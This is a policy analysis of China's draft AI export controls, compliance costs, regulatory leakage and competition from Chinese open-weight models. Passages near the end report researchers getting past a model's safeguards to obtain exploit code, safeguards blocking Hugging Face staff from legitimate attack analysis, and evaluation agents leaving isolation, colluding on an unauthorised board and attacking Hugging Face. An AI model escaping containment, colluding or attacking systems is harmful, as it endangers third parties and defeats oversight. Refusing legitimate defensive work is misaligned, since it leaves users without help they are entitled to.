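In October 2026 China proposed its first binding rules for advanced models outside its content and data regime. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI technologies could not be exported, and seventeen would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

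Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the items that China's export controls would cover. The bans would cover AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to evade detection, if the code could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also cover high-performance agents for those settings, and models offered as services after training on "core data", China's most sensitive class of data. Companies would need licences for tools that find software vulnerabilities, agents above certain performance levels, some chip designs, methods of running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and software that translates ethnic minority languages.

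For frontier models, the relevant item covers a model's "core technologies", which include its weights, source code and architecture. Reports differ on which models qualify. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, says a model qualifies only if it was trained on "important data", a class defined by the harm a leak could do, and either has 2 trillion parameters or ranks in the world's top ten. On that reading, a developer could avoid the rule by keeping important data out of its training set.

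The closer readings of the draft don't support this. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both treat important data as a separate item. For core technologies they list three alternatives, any of which is enough:

- at least 10²⁶ training operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a leading global level of capability, meaning a place in the top ten.

ChinaTalk reads the draft the same way. The important-data item has exclusions, for instance when such data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training set and the developer meets further conditions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a model that qualifies for one of these exclusions can still fall under the core-technology item.

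At present parameter count matters much more than compute. No released Chinese model reaches 10²⁶ operations, but ChinaTalk lists four with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, and many use designs that activate only a small part of the model for each task, which keeps the number of operations low for the model's size. A developer could stay under the parameter limit by building a slightly smaller model. The top-ten test would be harder to plan around, because it can depend on performance, usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name a body to do the ranking.

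One part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register with the commerce ministry, either before the export starts or, if it had already begun, before continuing. The duty applies to selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and passing control of its owner to a foreign company. ChinaTalk found no precedent for registration rules that took effect alongside a draft. It connects the change-of-control rule to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. Under the new rules, Manus would have remained within Beijing's reach even after moving its legal home.

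Consultation on the rest closed on 15 November. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state media commentary published two days later, still referred to proposed revisions. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also refer to proposed revisions. Neither law firm discusses anything after the deadline, so both texts may have been written before the dates they carry. On this evidence, the bans and licences were still a proposal at the start of December.

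### What the draft would do about open release

Even in final form, the catalogue would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model for download unless officials chose to use it that way. The controls would not cover AI technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. According to Akin, this exemption applies to every AI item, including those China would otherwise ban from export.

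China's commerce ministry promises automatic licences for new open releases. In answers reprinted in the Chinese news site IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it says such exports could basically go ahead as soon as the company files. A Chinese company that runs a model in its own data centre abroad would get the same treatment. The controls don't apply if foreigners use the model through an app or online service.

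A foreign customer could therefore ask a model hosted in China for help with a pathogen, and this rule would not restrict the answer. The rule governs who obtains the technology, but it does not require models to pass any test or developers to maintain any safeguards.

The draft would still give Beijing a power it has lacked. If an open release counts as an export that needs a licence, officials could refuse or delay the licence, even if they normally grant it automatically. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, says it is unclear what immediate clearance will mean in practice, and that the new compliance requirements could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. In the meantime, the draft may speed up releases. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

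### Safety, commerce or leverage?

The commerce ministry's stated reason for the controls is safety. According to Global Times, its spokesperson said that attackers could use AI-written malware against critical infrastructure, that the technology could threaten national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. The malware ban fits this explanation, as does the draft's biomedical ban on exporting gain-of-function techniques, which alter pathogens and can make them more dangerous.

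Most of China's export control list fits a safety purpose less well. A model could need a licence because many people use it or because its training was efficient, and neither makes it dangerous. ChinaTalk says the items on frontier models, chips and computing clusters mainly protect intellectual property. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) similarly spoke of preventing an outflow of core technologies. The solar items have no obvious connection with AI risk and also look like protection for an industry in which China leads.

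A third reading is that Beijing wants something to bargain with. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, presents the draft as a response to American chip restrictions, but offers little evidence beyond the timing and the ministry's own statements. The catalogue's history supports this reading better. According to The Straits Times, China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. Recent additions have covered rare earths and battery materials, where other countries depend on Chinese supply. The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country.

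Commercial protection explains more of the items than safety or leverage does. The exemption for open models is consistent with it, since Chinese companies have won users abroad by publishing weights. But it doesn't explain the malware and pathogen bans, so safety probably played a real but narrow part. Leverage is harder to judge because nobody has applied for a licence yet. The case for it would be much stronger if officials began refusing licences during a trade dispute.

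The United States tried something similar in January 2025 with a rule that controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover published weights, and the government rescinded it that May.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade,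 AI cooperation* in The Express Tribune (September 2026). The two governments planned the next exchange for no later than November. The incident channel could help in an emergency, but the September announcement imposed no duties on developers.

The United States and China accuse each other of acting in bad faith. American officials have talked about investigating and sanctioning Chinese companies for distilling American models. In reply, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused Washington of inventing grounds for sanctions and turning technology into a political weapon.

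American and Chinese officials could each correctly call the other country the non-participant. China has no binding duty to test for catastrophic risk, and its companies publish most of their leading models with official encouragement. The United States has no such duty either. It revoked the reporting order it once had, refused to sign in Paris, and now relies on an accord that nobody can enforce. The answer can also differ within one country, since California is inside on reporting accidents but the US federal government is not.

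The most capable closed models are American, so the lack of a US federal law leaves the largest share of new capability to company policy and a few state statutes. China's absence matters more for the models people can download, since most of its leading developers publish their weights.

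## Do safety rules drive developers to other countries?

In the ten-jurisdiction example, a safety rule lost much of its benefit when half of the regulated activity moved to the one jurisdiction without it. A real rule gives developers a reason to move only if moving frees them from the rule and costs less than complying.

### What compliance costs

Under safety rules, a developer has to evaluate its models, protect the weights from theft, and write reports for the regulator. It may also have to pay outside auditors. It risks fines and lawsuits, and it may have to release its models later than it wanted. Published estimates cover the cost of the evaluations and paperwork but include little information about the other costs.

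The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for frontier models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules. It covered the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation. The memo assumed that a developer would assign five extra staff to each model for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, pay outside experts $3,000 a day, and sometimes repeat the outside evaluation after failing it. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, it estimated about €640,000 for internal evaluation, €410,000 for external evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total of €1.4 million was 0.07 percent of the roughly €2 billion needed to build the model. For a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, compliance came to 1.34 percent of the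 cost of building it.

These shares are small partly because the memo counts the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can use again for later models. A tougher comparison uses the cost of the training itself. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The memo's €1.4 million, about $1.5 million, is 0.3 percent of that $500 million. If OpenAI had paid it for ten models, the total would have been 3 percent.

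*Red Teaming AI Policy* gives much higher figures for the AI Act, reporting that compliance can cost up to €400,000 per system and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. These figures may not conflict with the memo, because €400,000 is 17 percent of a €2.4 million project but 0.02 percent of a €2 billion one. Largely fixed compliance costs burden small developers most, but California and New York reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

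Most estimates of the work American rules require are in hours. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read the RAISE bill and estimate the work for a frontier developer. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The method is weak because it relies on chatbots' guesses rather than records of company spending. New York also later removed some of the bill's duties. But even at $395 an hour, the highest market rate in Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), the highest first-year estimate comes to only about $1.1 million.

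The same article covers a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's executive order. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across up to fifteen companies, or 333 hours each. Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, said this estimate was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Official estimates of this kind have a poor record. A 2018 review by Congress's audit office found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

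| Rule | Who estimated it, and how | Cost to one developer | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Parliament's draft | The Future Society, from salaries and audit fees | $1.5 million per model | 0.3% |
| New York's RAISE bill, before amendment | Rinehart, from chatbots' answers | Up to $1.1 million in the first year | 0.2% |
| Proposed US reporting rule | Commerce Department, in hours | $130,000 a year at $395 an hour | 0.03% |
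| Proposed US reporting rule | A company head's guess | Up to $815,500 a year | 0.2% |

None of these figures includes fines. American fines are low. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* puts the maximum in California at $1 million per violation, and in New York at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have allowed up to 10 percent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a $500 million training run, those maximums would be $50 million and $150 million. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with $10 billion in sales would be $300 million.

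The estimates also leave out the costs of security and delay. Security would be expensive if a law required protection against foreign intelligence services, and delay could cost even more. The Future Society assumed that internal tests of a 10²⁶ model would take more than five months and outside tests up to three, but it counted only the cost of labour. A developer that had to do all this testing between training and release could lose eight months, while open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones in less than a year. The actual delay should be far shorter, because neither the EU nor California requires approval before release and developers can do much of the testing while they build the model, though a licensing system would leave them less freedom to do so.

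A safety law gives developers a reason to move only if it adds to their costs, and they had already promised to do much of what current laws require. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that it largely replicates voluntary commitments (IAPP, *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*). The low estimates of what current laws cost are therefore a poor guide to what a stricter law would cost. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) compares the companies' investment in safety jobs to a rounding error beside their spending on capability. If a law had made OpenAI spend an extra tenth of its 2024 research computing budget on safety, the cost would have been $500 million a year.

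The burden of a fixed set of duties should shrink over time. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, but the number of reports it must file is not growing that fast. *Automated Compliance* (2026), a working paper on AI law, expects AI tools to take over some of the compliance work. The paper proposes laws that take effect only once the tools can do that work.

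### The game between regulators and companies

Moving abroad is only one way a company can respond to a rule. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses to comply or evade. The government can then tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to foreign companies whose products affect its citizens. Finally, a company can withdraw from the market.

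The game can therefore end with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. Partial evasion is likely when a regulator lacks the technical skill or political support to close loopholes. Withdrawal protects citizens from the product but denies them its benefits. Google left China rather than comply with its censorship laws, which shows that a large company will sometimes give up a large market.

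Countries compete for AI companies and investment. A company that saves money under light rules can share the gain with its host country through jobs, taxes and new data centres, which gives that country a reason to keep the rules light. Lancieri and colleagues warn that companies can capture a regulator, so that it serves their interests instead of the public's, and cite the Irish privacy regulator as an example.

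If governments try to stop all regulatory arbitrage by each insisting on their own rules, companies must build separate products or abandon some markets. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri treats this fragmentation as the downside of reducing arbitrage, and expects some countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules. His game-theory model has no numbers in it, so it can't predict how many companies would leave.

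### An invented example: sale or place of training?

Whether a developer gains by moving depends on what the rule applies to. Suppose it sells $10 billion a year, including $2 billion in country A, which introduces a safety rule. Compliance and delay would cost it $0.5 billion a year, and moving its training to country B, which has no such rule, would cost $0.3 billion a year. The table shows its annual sales minus these costs.

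| What A's rule attaches to | Stay and comply | Move training to B, keep selling in A | Stay, stop selling in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a model in A | $9.5bn | $9.2bn | $8.0bn |
| Training a model in A | $9.5bn | $9.7bn | $7.5bn |
| Either | $9.5bn | $9.2bn | $7.5bn |

If the rule applies to models sold in Country A, the developer complies, because leaving the market would lose it $2 billion, and moving the training would add $0.3 billion in costs without exempting it from the rule. If the rule applies only to models trained in Country A, the developer moves the training abroad and keeps all its sales. Country A then loses the laboratory but still imports the models.

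The move leaves the developer $0.2 billion a year better off, and the developer can offer B part of that gain. B can also subsidize the move. If moving cost $0.6 billion a year, the developer would stay without a subsidy, but slightly more than $0.1 billion a year from B would make moving worthwhile.

The table shows sales, but companies care about profit. If the developer made 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales in A, leaving that market would cost it only $0.4 billion, less than the cost of complying. It would then stop selling in A but would still have no reason to move. Small markets are the most likely to lose products this way.

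Many current frontier AI rules, including the EU's, apply to the sale or use of models as well as their development. New York's law covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A developer that moved from New York to Texas would therefore still be subject to the law unless it also kept its models out of New York.

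Some safety duties are harder to enforce through control of sales. SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections and a means of shutting a model down in place before they began training it. A country can refuse to admit a model trained without these precautions, but if an accident happens during training, there may never be a product to refuse. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 would also have put duties on compute providers. Such duties are easiest to enforce where the data centre is, so a developer might avoid them by using one abroad.

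### Threats to leave, and actual departures

No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved to another country to escape safety rules. The closest case in recent news is Manus, which moved from China to Singapore, but Manus built agents on other companies' models, and nothing suggests that a safety rule prompted the move.

Threats to leave are easier to find than actual departures. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the regulation, according to a Reuters report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The EU adopted the AI Act the following year, and OpenAI still operates there. In June 2025 the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, indicated to New York's legislators that developers would probably not offer advanced models in the state under the RAISE Act. The Act is not yet in force, so that prediction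 is untested.

Companies have had more success in changing the rules than in escaping them. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, had fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final amounts. New York also dropped a requirement for independent audits after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Threatening to leave can help a company in such negotiations even if it would never do so, because legislators can't easily tell whether the threat is serious.

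Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, kept a requirement that independent auditors check every year whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. The developers must also report the most dangerous incidents within 24 hours, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Technology companies lobbied hard against the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them, which suggests that at least two leading developers don't consider an annual audit a reason to leave.

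The lack of departures is good evidence that current rules have not driven companies abroad, but weak evidence about how companies would respond to stricter ones. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the European Commission's power to fine developers is even newer. A count of relocations would also miss a company that moves gradually, keeping its headquarters in place but building its next data centre elsewhere.

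### Products held back from Europe

Some companies have kept products out of the EU. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its AI features, Apple Intelligence, because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over using people's posts as training data.

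GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counted delayed and withheld releases across companies. Meta had the highest rate, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and about 15 percent in the UK. Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, no company delayed or withheld a publicly released model from either market, although several gave models only to selected organisations.

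Privacy and competition law were the clearest obstacles, and this pattern does not fit the idea that safety rules keep products away. Products were delayed in Britain even though it has no frontier AI statute. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and delays became rarer. GovAI suggests that companies may have become more commercial and better at compliance, and that regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

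Withholding a product also isn't leakage. Meta kept developing its models in the same places and under the same rules. Europeans had less access to those models, but the models posed the same risk to the rest of the world.

### What keeps developers where they are

A frontier developer that relocates has a lot of equipment to move. The Future Society estimates that, for a model trained with 10²⁶ floating-point operations, chips and other hardware account for about 97 percent of the investment, a year's salaries for 2 percent and electricity for less than 1 percent. A developer that ships its chips abroad cannot use them during the move and may need a US export licence.

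Electricity is cheap compared with the chips, but a large cluster needs more power than most sites can supply at short notice. Staff are a small part of the cost, but researchers who refused to emigrate would be hard to replace. Capital is more mobile, since an investor can finance a data centre in another country. A home government may also object to the departure, as China did when it had Meta's purchase of Manus reversed.

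These ties make it harder to move a whole company than a single training run. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that final runs used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024. If a rule applied only where the final run took place, a developer could avoid the rule without appearing to relocate. It could keep its staff and experiments at home and rent chips abroad for that run, or wait until its own chips became obsolete and install the next generation abroad.

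### What happened with polluting industries

Economists have studied a similar fear, called the pollution haven hypothesis, that strict environmental laws drive factories to countries with lax ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which concluded that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that regulation can lead companies to invent cleaner technologies. The article goes further and claims that investment flows towards regulated markets. But it acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment, so this is at best indirect evidence about AI.

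Some studies do find that regulation shifts production abroad. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) used data from 1966 to 1999 to measure how American multinationals responded to amendments to the Clean Air Act. Regulated companies increased their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and foreign output by 9 percent. The most heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries, which suggests that lax rules were not the main attraction.

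Activity may shift more easily within a country than between countries. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) compared American counties under strict air-quality rules with the rest. Between 1972 and 1987, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of this difference may come from growth in the other counties, so it isn't a count of jobs that moved. Still, it suggests that a US state has more reason than a country to worry about leakage, at least when its rule depends on where production takes place.

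Pollution rules usually apply where goods are produced. A steel mill that moves abroad escapes the rule and can still sell its steel at home. A developer could do the same by moving its training abroad if a safety rule applied where models are trained. A safety rule that applies to sales should cause less leakage. Under a rule based on the place of training, though, AI could be more mobile than heavy industry, because a developer can serve a model over a network to customers almost anywhere, while cement is too heavy to ship cheaply over long distances.

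A rule would keep most of its benefit if leakage were small. In the ten-jurisdiction example, if 5 percent of the nine jurisdictions' activity moved to the tenth, total yearly risk would rise from 1.9 to 2.3 percent, compared with 9.6 percent without the rule. But the environmental studies don't rule out much greater leakage from a rule that delayed releases for months and applied only to models trained in the country that imposed it.

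## Can developers under weaker rules undercut those who comply?

A developer that stays where it is and follows a safety rule can still lose customers to a foreign competitor that the rule doesn't cover. The competitor's model might be cheaper or refuse fewer requests. The rule loses some of its effect as soon as customers switch to a model with weaker safeguards. It loses more if the developer then cuts its precautions or its government relaxes the rule to help it compete.

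### Why Chinese open-weight models are cheaper

American developers worry most about competition from Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites an employee of OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models. He says Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

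Companies usually bill by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. 一色 compares list prices for a million tokens of input plus a million of output in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％*. The total is $60 for Anthropic's Fable 5, $35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $18 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and $5.80 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Larger gaps are easy to find between less similar products. *The Undercut*, from the newsletter AI Central, gets a ratio of 35 to 1 for input prices by comparing GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, although DeepSeek also offers a V4 Pro.

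Safety duties probably explain very little of the gap. If the invented developer with $10 billion in annual sales paid The Future Society's estimate of $1.5 million for each of ten models, compliance would cost 0.15 percent of its sales. Even the example's assumed $0.5 billion a year for compliance and delay is only 5 percent. Scrapping safety duties could pay for a 60 percent price cut only if they cost the developer at least $6 billion a year. Also, much of what American developers spend on safety is voluntary.

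Open weights are a better explanation for the low prices. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A host has no training costs to recover, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have to pay for their next model out of what they charge for the current one.

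NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* cites the Financial Times for two other causes of the lower prices, cheaper energy and more efficient models. Cheap Chinese electricity can't lower the price when a model is hosted elsewhere. Ollama, for example, offers Kimi K3 from servers in the United States and Europe. The Manhattan Institute also points to state subsidies and accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models, which would lower development costs. It doesn't say how much either lowers the price.

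The American company Cursor shows how cheaply a model can be sold under American law. It built its coding model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. 一色 reports that Cursor charges about a tenth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Cursor did a lot of further training itself, but it did not have to pay to develop the base model or cover whatever Moonshot spent on safety.

None of these sources measures how much of the price gap comes from lighter safety duties. That would require comparing similar models, sold in the same way, from developers under different rules.

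### Customers who want fewer refusals

Strict safeguards can drive away customers even when prices are competitive. When Anthropic released Fable 5, many users complained that its safeguards were too broad, as the company acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, a policy it says "carries real costs for us with customers".

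In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Its staff asked frontier models for help analysing the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the Manhattan Institute, the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

This is closer to the kind of undercutting people fear than the price gap is, because the customer left over a safety measure. But Hugging Face had a legitimate purpose, so a more precise filter or special access for defenders could have kept it as a customer. A criminal who switches for the same reason is a bigger problem, because the developer loses little money but its safeguards no longer prevent the crime. The available figures are token counts, which don't show why a customer switched.

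### What the OpenRouter figures count

Most of the evidence that customers are moving comes from OpenRouter's data, and the published shares differ because they count different things. An article in the National Law Review gives the best-known figure, 61 percent for Chinese models, as the level in mid-2026, but Gülen (2026) had already reported it on 25 February in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*. According to EVLN News' *China's AI Models Overtake US Usage for the First Time*, the figure covers a single week and only the ten most used models.

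In August, Minevich's *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026) still put the Chinese share above 60 percent. It put OpenRouter's traffic at more than 20 trillion tokens a week, less than half of what NDTV Profit reported for mid-June, so its numbers may have been out of date. 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* gives a lower range, but it covers only the tokens that American companies use. The Decoder reports the same data as if it covered the whole platform. The table adds figures from CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks AI models, and from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

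| Period in 2026 | Chinese share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–22 February | 61% | Tokens of the ten most used models | EVLN News |
| February to early July | 30–46% | Tokens used by American companies | 许 |
| Mid-April | 52% | Tokens in CodeSOTA's sample | CodeSOTA |
| Last week of June | 48% | All tokens | 一色 |
| July | 58% | Tokens used by American companies | 一色 |
| 7–13 September | 48% | All tokens | Yicai Global |

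The September share is based on Chinese models handling 61.2 trillion of a total of 127 trillion tokens. American models handled 21.8 trillion. The remaining 44 trillion is a lot for developers in other countries, so the two national counts may leave out some Chinese or American models.

Even so, Chinese models almost certainly gained a lot of share on OpenRouter, where they handled only 4.5 percent of American companies' tokens in the first half of 2025. But a developer can lose share without losing customers. According to CodeSOTA, Google's share fell from about 37 percent to 13 percent in a year and Anthropic's from about 25 to 12, while the number of tokens each handled grew several-fold. Much of the Chinese gain therefore came from new use.

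Tokens also differ in price. In the September week, customers used 2.8 times as many tokens from Chinese models as from American ones. If the Chinese models' tokens cost 80 percent less on average, customers would still have spent about 1.8 times as much on the American models.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts its share at 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens, with a bias towards open models. Its customers can change models easily, unlike a bank that has spent a year connecting its systems to one American developer.

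### Losing access to Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government briefly made two leading American models unavailable, which gave customers a strong reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

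On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A Harvard Law Review blog essay explains that the order was a letter issued under the export control rules. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of those powers on a particular frontier model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

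The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order cut off a capability that a foreign user could still get from a Chinese developer.

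The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back the next day. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also restricted at first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners. The newspaper Dawn reports that OpenAI let the government approve every customer, while the National Law Review says this applied to certain customers. AI Central dates the public launch to 9 July, after about twenty organisations had had access for 13 days.

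Dawn reported that the restrictions increased interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. The founder of a music start-up told the paper that losing Fable had made him see open models as an alternative, and another executive said that depending on one frontier model made a product less reliable. They worried that access could end suddenly, a problem that a strict rule would not create if companies could read it in advance.

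Dawn also reports that the combined OpenRouter share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 percent to 33 percent between January and June. The order came on 12 June, so it can't explain most of that fall. Chinese models had handled more than 30 percent of American companies' tokens every week since 8 February. In mid-September Yicai Global reported that Chinese models had handled more tokens than American ones for twenty consecutive weeks, so that run began in late April. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek in June, but its chief executive gave cost as the reason.

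The best hint of an effect is in the July data. The Chinese share of American companies' tokens, which had peaked at 46 percent in the earlier data, reached 63 percent for a time in the first week of July and 58 percent for the month, according to 一色, citing a financial newsletter. AI Central also says Chinese use surged during the suspension, but gives no weekly numbers. However, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, close to the date of the order, and customers may simply have liked it. A better test would compare companies that had been using Fable with similar ones that hadn't.

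Neither Anthropic nor the government had weaker safeguards after the episode. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. The company also asked for the same binding rules to apply to all frontier developers.

### How developers and governments respond to rivals

Some companies have already set out what they will do if a rival takes fewer precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that under the new version Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant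 lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a narrower clause, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area where another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the other developer has done and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was planning to revise the framework, which could alter the clause (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

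Staying safer than the rival is easy if the rival has no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is harder to meet, but an open release abroad can weaken it too. Once anyone can download a dangerous model, OpenAI could argue that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the danger.

These clauses are good evidence that developers expect competition to affect their precautions, but weaker evidence about jurisdictions outside the rules, because neither clause depends on where the rival is based. For example, Anthropic could decide not to pause because of competition from OpenAI, which is subject to the same state law.

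Governments have also relaxed their rules. AI Central reports that President Trump called off the signing of an AI order on 21 May, after lobbying by allies of the technology industry, and pulled the same document again on 8 July. A draft would have allowed up to 90 days of government review before a model's release. In July Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. The newsletter's account is hard to reconcile with the order Trump signed on 2 June, which provides for up to 30 days of access. But if the draft did allow 90 days, competition probably helped shorten the review.

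China made a similar choice in 2023. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, while keeping its security assessments and content controls. It cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage.

### Pauses in spite of competition

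Several developers increased their precautions in the summer and autumn of 2026, although in the race model described earlier, a team close behind its rival always has a reason to cut them.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own, taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

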